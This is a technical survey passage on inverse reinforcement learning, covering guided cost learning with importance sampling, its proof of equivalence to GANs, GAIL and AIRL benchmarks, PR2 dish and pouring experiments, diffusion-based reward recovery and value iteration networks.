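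Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, use no random samples. In each round, an optimal control solver computes the best trajectory under the current cost, and they estimate $Z$ from this trajectory and the demonstration. On three simulated courses with obstacles, the method converged in six, two and two rounds. Path integral IRL with 20 samples failed to learn to avoid the obstacles, which Mehrdad and colleagues attribute mainly to two conflicting cost features. Their cost is a weighted sum of a few features, and a neural network would probably need many more trajectories to constrain it.

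For driving, engineers can build knowledge about vehicles into the sampler. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) generates collision-free paths and smooths them until a car could follow them, since paths with sharp corners would be useless for estimating $Z$. It then adds speed profiles that stay within acceleration limits.

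### What happens without importance weights

Path integral IRL also drops the importance weights and sums $e^{-c}$ over the samples. This changes the model to $q(\tau)\,e^{-c(\tau)}/Z$, because an unweighted average over samples from $q$ estimates that distribution's partition function, $\int q(\tau)\,e^{-c(\tau)}\,d\tau$. Relative entropy IRL uses the same form on purpose, with $q$ as a baseline that the model should stay close to. In both cases, the cost describes only how the demonstrations differ from the baseline.

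This becomes a problem when someone uses the cost without the baseline. Suppose the demonstrations are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, so the true cost is $x^2/2$, and the samples are drawn from one with variance 2. The sample density already accounts for $x^2/4$, so training without weights learns only the remaining $x^2/4$. A maximum-entropy policy for that cost has variance 2, twice the correct value.

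Finn and colleagues tested this on a simulated point mass in an appendix to *Guided Cost Learning*. They drew 40 demonstrations from four known distributions, in which the mass travels to the origin from different starting positions. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learned and true trajectory distributions, which is zero if the two are identical, and summed it over 100 time steps.

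| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| True density of the demonstrations | KL divergence 230.66 |
| Gaussian guess at that density | KL divergence 272.71 |
| No importance weights | Similar mean, variance much too large |
| No entropy term in the policy's objective | Similar mean, zero variance |

The Gaussian guess raised the divergence by a modest 18%. Dropping the weights caused the kind of error that the one-dimensional example predicts. The entropy term favours sampling policies that vary their behaviour. Without it, the policy settles on the single highest-reward trajectory, which gives the right average path but doesn't show how much the demonstrators vary.

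Even the best version had a divergence of about 2.3 per time step, so it did not match the true distribution exactly. The test was also easy, because simple linear motion and Gaussian demonstrations suit a Gaussian guess. The test supports keeping the weights and the entropy term, but it gives little assurance that the guess would work as well for a robot arm whose demonstrators solve a task in several ways.

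## Guided cost learning: training the cost and the sampling policy together

In guided cost learning, the sampling policy is the robot's own controller. The controller and the cost improve together during training, and as the controller improves, its trajectories become more useful for learning the cost.

Most earlier IRL methods solved the whole control problem for each candidate cost and then compared the result with the demonstrations. On a robot with unknown dynamics, solving that problem even once takes many runs. Finn and colleagues reversed the nesting. Their method is a policy search with some cost learning between its steps:

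1. Run the current controller a few times and record the trajectories. The first controller is either random or a fit to the demonstrations that roughly follows their average.
2. Add the new trajectories to a sample set that keeps everything from earlier rounds.
3. Update the cost network with many small gradient steps. Each step draws a random batch of demonstrations and a random batch of samples, adds the demonstrations to the samples, and computes the importance-weighted gradient from the previous section.
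4. Improve the controller slightly against the new cost, then return to step 1.

The same robot runs train both the cost network and the controller, so learning the cost needs no extra runs. Unlike in ordinary mini-batch training, the small-batch gradient in step 3 is biased, because the logarithm of $Z$ does not split into a sum over samples. Finn and colleagues found that training worked anyway.

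### Why the controller approaches the ideal sampler

In step 4, the controller does more than look for cheap trajectories. It minimises its expected cost minus its entropy, and this objective has a useful form. If $q$ is the controller's distribution over trajectories and $p = e^{-c}/Z$ is the MaxEnt model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[c(\tau)] - H(q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) - \log Z.$$

$Z$ does not depend on the controller, so minimising the left side minimises the KL divergence between $q$ and $p$. The divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, the ideal sampling distribution.

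The earlier example had three trajectories with costs of 0, 1 and 3. The poor sampler, which mostly produces the highest-cost trajectory, has an objective of 2.36. A sampler that always produces the lowest-cost trajectory gets 0, and the ideal sampler gets $-\log 1.418 = -0.35$. The sampler that always produces the lowest-cost trajectory would estimate $Z = 1$ in every batch, which is about 30% too low, and the error would not show up as variation between batches.

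On a robot, the controller's trajectory distribution only approximately matches the ideal one. The cost changes in every round, so the ideal distribution keeps changing too. The controller's distribution is also a single Gaussian, so it cannot match an ideal distribution with several peaks.

### Improving the controller with few runs

For step 4, Finn and colleagues adapted a method that Levine and Abbeel had published in 2014. A run lasts five seconds and has 100 time steps. At each step $t$, the controller computes the motor torques $u_t$ as a linear function of the state $x_t$ and adds Gaussian noise. The method also fits a linear model of the robot's motion at each time step,

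$$x_{t+1} \approx A_t x_t + B_t u_t + d_t,$$

by regression on the latest trajectories. With a linear model and a quadratic approximation of the cost, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard algorithm from control theory, finds the best controller in one backward sweep from the last time step to the first.

The regression has very little data. In the hardest simulated task, the state has 26 numbers and the arm has seven torques, so each row of the model has 34 coefficients, but five runs give only five data points per time step. The method therefore fits a rough global model, a mixture of Gaussians, to the transitions from all time steps and rounds, and uses it as a prior for each regression. This works because the dynamics at neighbouring time steps are similar.

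A linear model is accurate only near the trajectories that produced it, and LQR could propose a controller that moves the arm far from them. Each update must therefore satisfy $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \hat q) \le \epsilon$, where $\hat q$ is the previous controller. The two distributions share the same dynamics, which cancel, so the divergence depends only on how the two controllers choose torques. LQR can enforce the limit by adding a penalty to the cost for torques that the previous controller would rarely have chosen. In *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (2015), a line search finds the strength of this penalty in three to five rounds of LQR.

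The limit also stops the controller from exploiting an early, unreliable cost too quickly. The limit can grow or shrink during training, depending on whether the last update lowered the cost as much as the linear model predicted. But since the cost network changes between rounds, a better controller can appear worse under the new cost. Finn and colleagues therefore measure both the predicted and the actual improvement with the cost that the controller was optimising at the time.

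### The cost network

The cost of a state and its torques is

$$c_\theta(x_t, u_t) = \lVert A y_t + b \rVert^2 + w_u \lVert u_t \rVert^2, \qquad y_t = f_\theta(x_t),$$

where $f_\theta$ is a neural network that turns the state into 20 or 100 learned features. Training sets $A$, $b$ and the network's weights, while the torque weight $w_u$ stays fixed. In the simulated tasks the network has two hidden layers, and the whole cost has between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters.

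The network starts out as the identity function. Its first layer holds the identity matrix and its negative, which loses no information because $x = \max(x, 0) - \max(-x, 0)$. Training therefore begins with a quadratic cost on the raw state and adds more complicated shapes. Finn and colleagues found that this initialisation improved generalisation. They also added two penalties, one on abrupt changes in the cost along a demonstration and one on increases in it.

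A sum of squares is never negative, so the network cannot reduce the loss by pushing the cost of a demonstration towards minus infinity. It could, however, lower the estimate of $\log Z$ without limit by raising the cost of the samples, so adding the demonstrations to the samples is still necessary.

### Simulated tasks

Finn and colleagues compared the method with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, which they extended from linear costs to neural networks. There were three tasks in a physics simulator:

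- moving a point around obstacles in two dimensions, with simple dynamics but a complicated cost;
- reaching for a target past obstacles with a three-joint arm;
- pushing a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-joint arm.

Peg insertion was the hardest task because the peg touches the table and small errors matter. The true cost, used to generate the demonstrations, combined the squared distance $d^2$ between the peg and its target with a term $\log(d^2 + \alpha)$. The logarithm makes a narrow dip around the target, so closing the last few millimetres still lowers the cost noticeably. A quadratic cost on the raw state cannot represent this dip.

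The researchers ran each method four times from each of four test conditions on every task. Guided cost learning generally succeeded at harder tasks than the two older methods. More samples helped the older methods little because all their samples came from the same distribution. If samples from that distribution rarely bring the peg near the hole, a larger batch mostly adds failures.

The sample counts favoured the older methods because they left out the runs needed to train a controller on the finished cost. But the demonstrations came from the same kind of policy search that guided cost learning uses to train its controller. This gave guided cost learning an advantage, because a linear controller was certain to be able to reproduce the demonstrations, which is not guaranteed when they come from humans.

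### Dishes and almonds on the PR2

The real-world tests used one seven-joint arm of the PR2, a research robot. People guided the arm by hand to record 20 to 30 demonstrations per task. Both guided cost learning and relative entropy IRL started from a controller fitted to these demonstrations.

In the first task, the robot had to place a plate gently into a specific slot of a dish rack. A trial succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot. The researchers had first tried writing a cost by hand, but the resulting motion was so aggressive that it cracked a plate. Demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43 cm rack, and cost learning then ran on a tenth position between them.

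The second task was to pour almonds from one cup into another. The success rate is the share of the 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two positions of that cup. The robot could locate the target cup only through its camera. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, turned each picture into two feature points, which were part of the cost's input.

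| Task and cost | Relative entropy IRL | Controller trained alongside the cost | New controller on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine cost | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The affine cost has the same formula as the neural one but uses the raw input instead of learned features. Its failure at pouring is plausible because the cup must stay upright until it reaches the target and only then tilt. A quadratic cost is convex, so a state halfway between two others never costs more than their average. A half-tilted cup halfway to the target would spill the almonds, but it cannot cost much more than the average of the correct start and end states.

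Guided cost learning used 90 sampled runs for the dish, 75 for one cup position and 130 for the other. At five seconds each, the 90 runs add up to less than eight minutes of motion. Relative entropy IRL had 100 runs for the dish and 150 for each cup position, so a shortage of samples does not explain its results. As in simulation, these counts exclude the runs used to train a new controller on a finished cost.

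### A cost that is right only near the samples

In the pouring task, the controller trained together with the cost put 84.7% of the almonds into the cup, or about 13 of 15 on average. Re-optimisation, which trains a new controller on the finished cost, delivered 34%, or about five almonds. If the cost had captured the pouring task in general, the new controller should have done about as well as the old one.

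Finn and colleagues conclude that the learned cost is local. Training changes the cost only through demonstrations and sampled trajectories, and the samples stay near the path of a controller that started from the demonstrations and changed in small steps. Outside that region, training does not constrain the network's output, so a new controller that strays there can get a low cost for a movement that spills everything.

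The controller inside the loop can run into the same errors, but if a mistake in the cost leads it to a bad movement, the next batch of samples includes that movement and training raises the cost of that movement. Each version of the cost only has to guide the controller in the right direction for one limited step, so the final version isn't guaranteed to lead a new controller to a good solution on its own.

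*Guided Cost Learning* also suggests that demonstrations cover only a small part of the ways a task can vary. Running the loop on a new cup position provides samples from that situation, which help the network learn what separates success from failure. On the paper's hardest tasks, rerunning the whole loop for each new situation usually succeeded more often than reusing a finished cost. The paper proposes training on many situations in succession until the cost works in all situations, and in the meantime suggests keeping the policy and discarding the cost.

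Following this advice gives up much of the reason for doing IRL, since a learned reward is supposed to carry over to situations where the original policy fails. In the pouring task, guided cost learning is mainly an imitation method that needs around 100 practice runs for each new cup position.

The dish cost did carry over to new slots. One likely reason is the design of its input, which gave the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so new slots produced almost the same inputs as old ones. The pouring network, by contrast, had to learn from 30 demonstrations how the gripper's position should relate to two feature points in a camera image. The experiments do not test this explanation.

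An attempt to learn the cost directly from image pixels failed. Finn and colleagues say the problem was too underdetermined, meaning that too many costs fit the data. They add that camera images differ a lot between demonstrations and the robot's own runs, especially when a person guides the arm by hand. A network with millions of pixels to choose from can use these differences to tell the two sets apart without learning anything about pouring.

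### What later methods kept

Later methods mostly kept alternating between cost and policy updates but replaced the linear controller. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) trained neural network policies with trust region policy optimisation, which also limits the KL divergence of each update. A variant of guided cost learning that treated each whole trajectory as one sample learned only the simplest of their four benchmark tasks, so they switched to single state-action pairs.

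Several newer methods use a planner as the sampler. Model-predictive path integral control (MPPI) samples many short action sequences, predicts their outcomes with a model, and averages them with weights that favour low cost. Ghanem and colleagues used MPPI in every method in their 2025 comparison, including guided cost learning. On a simulated running robot, guided cost learning had a normalised score of −0.23, compared with −0.54 for Fu and colleagues' method and 0.50 for Ghanem and colleagues' own method, which updates the cost after every observation. The scores of the first two varied by more than 1 between runs, so the comparison does not show which of them is better. The scores are averages over the whole of training, so they reflect how fast a method learns as well as its final performance.

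Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, found a case where the learned reward was more useful than the policy, the reverse of the pouring result. They recorded one trajectory of a small real car and trained in simulation. A neural policy trained together with its reward strayed an average of 0.56 m from the recorded path. When they discarded that policy and planned with MPPI on the same reward, with some hand tuning, the error fell to 0.37 m. Also using MPPI as the sampler during training reduced it to 0.17 m. These figures cover only each method's best five laps. A car that replans 20 times a second can recover from small errors, and its state is much simpler than an arm's, so the result does not show that a pouring cost would transfer as well.

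Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, limit how far the reward, rather than the policy, can change in one step. They prove that every step makes the demonstrations more probable if the policy is exactly optimal for the current reward. Their practical algorithm only approximates this condition.

The sample set and repeated cost updates have also been used in language model training. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward network learns to score the steps of written reasoning. It trains on batches drawn from past outputs and takes several gradient steps for each policy update, because with only one it lagged behind the policy.

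In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) trained real robot arms from scratch using camera images and demonstrations that contained only observations, without the expert's actions. In under 40 minutes, a robot learned to pick up and place an object with 82% success at the best saved checkpoint, averaged over three training runs with 50 test trials in total. The final checkpoint reached 68%. Behaviour cloning, which also received the expert's actions, reached 12%.

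Their system replaces most parts of guided cost learning. The planner predicts outcomes with a neural model of the robot's surroundings instead of fitted linear dynamics. The reward update drops the importance weights and uses the difference between the average reward of the demonstrations and that of all stored experience, with a penalty on large reward gradients.

The reward network also never receives raw pixels. A separate encoder compresses the images and is trained only to predict what the robot will observe next. When the reward and value losses also trained the encoder, its output collapsed in four of five runs, and the reward could no longer separate the demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour. This fits the earlier failure with pixels, since in both cases the demonstrations alone gave too little information to learn a good description of the image. After moving to a new placing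 direction, the robot reached 94% success, against 53% when trained from scratch, but the reward kept training on the new task. The test therefore resembles rerunning guided cost learning for a new cup position and does not measure how well a finished reward transfers.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the alternation. It first fits a diffusion policy, a model that generates actions by gradually removing noise, to the demonstrations. Under the maximum-entropy model with a uniform reference policy, any change to an action that makes it more probable also raises its long-term value $Q$, so the diffusion policy provides the slope of $Q$ without any trial runs. A second network estimates the soft value $V$ of each state, and the reward follows from the difference between $Q$ and the discounted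 value of the next state.

On four simulated benchmarks, this was two to three times as fast as the fastest alternative in most settings and recovered rewards at least as well. But the diffusion policy trains only on states the demonstrators visited, so its slopes for other states are extrapolations.

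## Guided cost learning as a generative adversarial network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) alternates between two updates, much as guided cost learning does. It consists of a generator, which turns random noise into samples such as images, and a discriminator, a classifier that outputs the probability $D$ that a sample is real data and not the generator's output. The discriminator trains on an equal mix of real and generated samples, and the generator trains to raise the $D$ of its own samples. If real samples have density $p$ and generated ones have density $q$, the best possible discriminator is

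$$D^* = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

A sample three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output gets a $D$ of 0.75. Once the generator matches the data, every sample gets 0.5.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues proved in 2016 that guided cost learning is a GAN with a special discriminator. The demonstrations are the real data, and the policy is the generator.

### A discriminator that contains the policy's density

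An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio, because the density of a typical image generator's output is hard to compute. A robot's control program, however, gives the probability of each action. Finn, Christiano and colleagues therefore put the known $q(\tau)$ into the formula and let the network supply only $p$, in the form of the MaxEnt model (written with costs):

$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)} + q(\tau)}, \qquad \log\frac{D_\theta}{1-D_\theta} = -c_\theta(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau).$$

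The right-hand formula is the input to the classifier's final sigmoid. The only change from an ordinary classifier is the subtracted $\log q(\tau)$ term. $Z$ is a single trainable number that sets the bias.

In guided cost learning, the best cost function is the one that makes $\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c}$ equal to the density of the demonstrations. It is the same for every policy, whereas the best discriminator in an ordinary GAN changes whenever the generator does. Finn, Christiano and colleagues suggested that this difference might make training much more stable.

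### The proof

Let $\mu$ be the equal mix of demonstrations and policy samples, and let $\tilde\mu = \frac{1}{2Z}e^{-c_\theta} + \frac12 q$ be the model's estimate of its density. The usual classification loss then becomes

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_p[c_\theta] + \log Z - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log\tilde\mu] + 2\log 2.$$

Only the second and fourth terms contain $Z$. Setting the derivative with respect to $Z$ to zero gives

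$$Z = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{\tilde\mu(\tau)}\right],$$

which is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, with the demonstrations added to the samples as in guided cost learning.

The gradient with respect to the cost network's weights is

$$\nabla_\theta L_D = \mathbb{E}_p[\nabla_\theta c_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{e^{-c_\theta}}{Z\,\tilde\mu}\,\nabla_\theta c_\theta\right].$$

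The IRL loss is $\mathbb{E}_p[c_\theta] + \log\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{-c_\theta}/\tilde\mu]$. Differentiating the logarithm divides by the estimate of $Z$, so the result is the same expression.

The last part concerns the generator. There are two common losses for training one, $\log(1-D)$ and $-\log D$, and the proof uses their sum. This sum is minus the log-odds above, so

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D_\theta) - \log D_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_q[c_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log q] + \log Z.$$

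$Z$ is fixed while the policy trains, which leaves expected cost minus entropy, the objective of the controller in guided cost learning.

The three trajectories from the earlier example, with costs of 0, 1 and 3, show what the discriminator outputs when the costs are already right and the policy is poor:

| Cost | Demonstrators' probability | Policy's probability | $D$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
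| 0 | 0.705 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 0.259 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.90 | 0.04 | −3.24 |

The policy trains on the log-odds and shifts towards the first two trajectories. When it matches the demonstrators, $D$ is 0.5 in every row and the log-odds are zero. The cost network still outputs 0, 1 and 3, but $-\log q$ now cancels the differences between these costs.

### What the proof assumes

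The equivalence between guided cost learning and a GAN requires a policy whose density can be computed. The simple formula also assumes deterministic dynamics, although transition probabilities again cancel from the ratios when the dynamics are stochastic. The importance weights use the current model's density in place of the unknown density of the demonstrations. The gradients of the discriminator loss and the inverse reinforcement learning objective agree only when $Z$ is optimal for the current cost, and taking a few gradient steps on $Z$ and $\theta$ together meets this condition only approximately.

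The proof also treats the weights $1/\tilde\mu$ as constants when differentiating the IRL loss, even though $\tilde\mu$ contains the cost. This is valid because $\tilde\mu$ is only used to estimate $Z$, and the true $Z$ does not depend on it. Differentiating through the weights would multiply each trajectory's contribution to the second term by $1 - D$, which is close to zero for the trajectories that most resemble demonstrations, so the gradient would be wrong.

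The result concerns exact averages, so it does not guarantee that training on a limited number of samples converges. The paper contains no experiments.

Since the policy's density is known, one could also train it without a discriminator by maximising the probability of the demonstrations, which is behaviour cloning. Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue that adversarial training can still be better when the policy is too simple to represent everything the demonstrators do. For example, if demonstrators pass an obstacle on both sides, a single-Gaussian policy trained by cloning aims at the obstacle. The adversarial loss penalises collisions, so the policy tends to settle on one side, which loses the variety in the demonstrations but is something a demonstrator might have done.

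### Imitation that leaves no reward behind

Ho and Ermon (2016) derived a similar algorithm by a different route in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They worked with a policy's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. They proved that if IRL can choose any cost function, reinforcement learning on the resulting cost gives a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The costs serve as Lagrange multipliers for the constraint that the two occupancy measures match.

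Exactly matching the expert's occupancy measure is not useful with limited data, because most state-action pairs in a large environment never occur in the demonstrations and the policy would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore added a penalty on the cost function. With their penalty, the problem becomes minimising the difference between the expert's and the policy's occupancy measures, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A classifier that separates expert pairs from policy pairs estimates this divergence.

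The resulting method, GAIL, alternates between one gradient step on the discriminator and one step of trust region policy optimization (TRPO). Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their $D$ is high for the policy's behaviour and $\log D$ is the cost.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) was tested on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder physics tasks, it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance for almost every number of demonstrations. A simulated humanoid trained with GAIL matched the expert with every dataset, whereas behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Behaviour cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching with a simple arm. GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it needed about as much interaction with the simulator as TRPO had needed to train the expert on the true cost.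 Guided cost learning needs far fewer runs because it uses a fitted motion model.

GAIL's discriminator does not contain the policy's density, so its optimal output depends on the current policy. It rewards actions that the policy takes less often than the expert and penalises those it takes more often. When the policy matches the expert, the output is 0.5 everywhere, and a new policy trained on that signal would learn no preference between actions. In practice the match is never perfect, but the discriminator's output then reflects the last policy's mistakes rather than the expert's goals. Users of GAIL therefore keep the policy and discard the discriminator.

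*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why matching occupancies does not help us fit a value function afterwards to recover the expert's preferences. Matching constrains how often the policy visits each state-action pair, but it does not force any value function to satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to its reward and the value of the next state.

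### From whole trajectories to single steps

The GAN form of guided cost learning recovers a cost function, but its estimates are very noisy because it classifies whole trajectories. The density of a trajectory is a product of one factor per step, so small differences between the policy and the model multiply. Suppose that each action is a number with Gaussian noise and that the policy's mean is off by 0.2 standard deviations at every step. Then 100 single-step samples from this policy are about as useful as 96 from the ideal policy, while 100 trajectories of 100 steps are only about as useful as two.

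Adding the demonstrations to the samples limits the importance weights to $2Z$, but it doesn't add data. Fifty demonstrations give the classifier only 50 positive examples, however long each one is, and a neural network can memorise 50 examples. A single label per trajectory also doesn't show which steps were bad.

Fu and colleagues therefore moved the classifier to single state-action pairs:

$$D_\theta(s,a) = \frac{e^{f_\theta(s,a)}}{e^{f_\theta(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

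Here $f_\theta$ is a network with the sign of a reward. The policy trains on the log-odds, in which the common denominator cancels:

$$\log D_\theta - \log(1 - D_\theta) = \log\frac{e^{f_\theta}}{e^{f_\theta}+\pi} - \log\frac{\pi}{e^{f_\theta}+\pi} = f_\theta(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s).$$

Summed over a trajectory, this is the total learned reward plus a bonus for unlikely actions. The bonus averages to the policy's entropy, so the expected sum is again the maximum-entropy objective.

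If demonstrators choose the first of two actions in a state 80% of the time, the optimal $f$ equals the logarithm of their action probabilities, −0.22 for the first action and −1.61 for the second. A policy that picks each action half the time receives rewards of +0.47 and −0.92, so it shifts towards the first. Once it also picks the first action 80% of the time, both rewards are zero, but $f$ is still higher for the first action. By then, GAIL's discriminator would no longer distinguish the two actions.

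The proof holds only approximately for the per-step version. The per-step gradient weights states by how often the current policy visits them, while the IRL gradient weights them by how often the optimal policy for the current reward does. The two gradients agree only once the current policy is optimal for that reward.

It also changes the meaning of the learned function. The logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is the advantage, the amount by which an action's long-term value exceeds the value of the state. The advantage depends on the consequences of an action in the training environment. Fu and colleagues later split $f$ into a reward and a shaping term so that the reward could be used in environments where actions have different consequences.

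### The benchmark without transfer

Fu and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, and making a four-legged "ant", a swimmer and a two-legged "half-cheetah" move forward. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained with TRPO on the true reward. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
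|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Single steps | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| Single steps, reward depends on the state only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

On Ant, the trajectory version got less than a third of the expert's score, and on Swimmer it did no better than random actions, which scored −11.5. Fu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Since the trajectory version and guided cost learning have the same objective, the failure comes from estimation and does not contradict the equivalence proof.

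The per-step method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), came close to the expert on all four tasks and scored about the same as GAIL. Ho and Ermon had argued that learning a cost function first is an indirect and slow way to imitate, but doing so did not lower performance in this test, except in the version whose reward could depend only on the state, which lost half the score on HalfCheetah. Fu and colleagues introduced that restriction for use in changed environments.

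These scores measure the policy trained alongside the reward, in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Fu and colleagues compare this to testing on the training set. The table therefore shows that AIRL imitates well, but not that it learns the correct reward.

### Adversarial rewards in new domains

Poker is a harder test because players cannot see each other's cards and the payoff comes only at the end of a hand. In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from over a million recorded decisions in heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. They then used a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a new player on each finished reward, and had it play against a DQN trained on the ordinary payoffs.

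The player trained on AIRL's reward lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. Professionals consider a margin of 50 meaningful, and a player who always folds loses 750 against an opponent who never folds. Silue and colleagues' own version won 96 per hand. It adds a loss that pulls the policy directly towards the experts' actions, and it adds noise to the policy's actions to keep the discriminator from overfitting.

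Part of AIRL's loss may come from the data. Players who fold never reveal their cards, so the records contain no folds, and neither reward could reflect when an expert gives up a hand. Silue and colleagues also compared their method only with plain AIRL, not with newer methods.

Economists have started to use adversarial IRL to model choices. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the approach has a statistical justification because, with enough data, training against a logistic classifier is equivalent to an optimally weighted method of simulated moments. This standard economic method fits a model by matching averages of simulated data to averages of real data. Economists normally have to choose which averages to match, but in adversarial IRL the discriminator finds them. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*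 (2026) applies AIRL to electricity use, with a separate reward for each cluster of consumers, and notes that the method doesn't identify a single true reward.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a classifier to distinguish human-written demonstrations from a language model's responses. The classifier's only inputs are a small, fixed set of interpretable features of each response, so people can inspect the reward and see how much each feature affects it. However, this brings back the hand-chosen features that deep IRL was meant to replace.

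### Rewards from diffusion and flow models

Since about 2024, researchers have replaced the discriminator's simple network with a diffusion model. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) gives a common form. One network learns to remove noise from state-action pairs, and an extra input tells it whether a pair comes from the expert or from the policy. If $L^+$ is its error on a pair under the "expert" label and $L^-$ its error under the "policy" label, then

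$$D = \sigma(L^- - L^+), \qquad \log D - \log(1-D) = L^- - L^+,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A pair earns a high reward if it is easier to denoise as expert behaviour. *SD2AIL* (2025) also builds the diffusion loss into the discriminator, and adds synthetic demonstrations.

*FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching, a related technique that learns to move random noise step by step to the data and is faster to sample from. A large flow model provides the reward for a small policy network. The method had the best final performance on five of six simulated tasks. On a simulated walker, it reached a return of 4,287, compared with 5,357 for the expert and 2,091 for a diffusion policy that cloned the same data. With a very poor expert, whose return was 265, cloning did better, reaching 247 compared with 99 for FM-IRL.

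Wan and colleagues warn that such an expressive discriminator easily overfits the expert data and then gives misleading rewards in unfamiliar states. They therefore also train the small policy to stay close to actions that the flow model generates. Some of the improvement may come from this direct imitation, so the scores are weak evidence of how good the reward is on its own.

The log-odds in these systems have the same form as AIRL's reward, but the discriminator does not contain the policy's density. When the policy matches the expert, $L^-$ and $L^+$ are equal and the reward is zero everywhere, as in GAIL, so a better classifier can improve imitation without producing a better reward function.

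In their work on IRL without alternating updates, Chen and colleagues correlated learned rewards with the true rewards on six simulated tasks. Two methods with diffusion discriminators, DRAIL and DIFO, had average correlations of 0.63 and 0.68, about the same as AIRL's 0.66. Their own method, which uses a diffusion policy instead of a discriminator, reached 0.77.

*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) also recovers the reward from a diffusion policy. The method computes the direction in which the policy would change an action as the gradient of an energy function, which gives each action a single number. Without this constraint, the directions can contradict each other, so that action A seems better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

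The negative of the energy equals the expert's advantage plus an unknown amount for each state, because a slope over actions gives no information about how good the state is. It can therefore be used to rank actions within a state but not to compare states. AIRL's unrestricted $f$ recovers nearly the same quantity, but here no adversarial training is needed.

Chen and colleagues train a separate network to estimate the unknown amount, using the fact that no reward follows after a task has ended. Their rewards were worse on all the tasks without this network. Ji and colleagues instead subtract the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state. They then trained new policies on two simulated robot-arm tasks, keeping the reward fixed. Policies trained on the raw energy plateaued early, while those trained on the corrected energy did nearly as well as those trained on a hand-designed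 dense reward. Adding a signal for completing the task gave the best results. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an error in the state-dependent part can change which policy is best over a whole task, and they describe the energy mainly as a guide for choosing between actions.

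## Learning rewards through a differentiable planner on a map

Deep MaxEnt keeps the planner outside the network and uses it only to compute expected visits. A differentiable planner, meaning one that errors can be backpropagated through, can instead be placed inside the network as a stack of layers that turns the reward map into a choice of action. Training compares this choice with the expert's action and backpropagates the error through the planning steps to the reward.

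### Value iteration as a convolutional network

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, noticed that value iteration on a grid uses the same operations as an image network. One sweep of ordinary value iteration computes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

On a grid, a move reaches only neighbouring cells, so the sum over next states covers a 3×3 block. If moves work the same way everywhere, this sum is a convolution of the value map, with one filter per action. Each filter's weights are the discounted transition probabilities for its action. Taking the maximum over actions gives the new value map. Repeating these two steps $K$ times performs $K$ sweeps of value iteration with the same weights.

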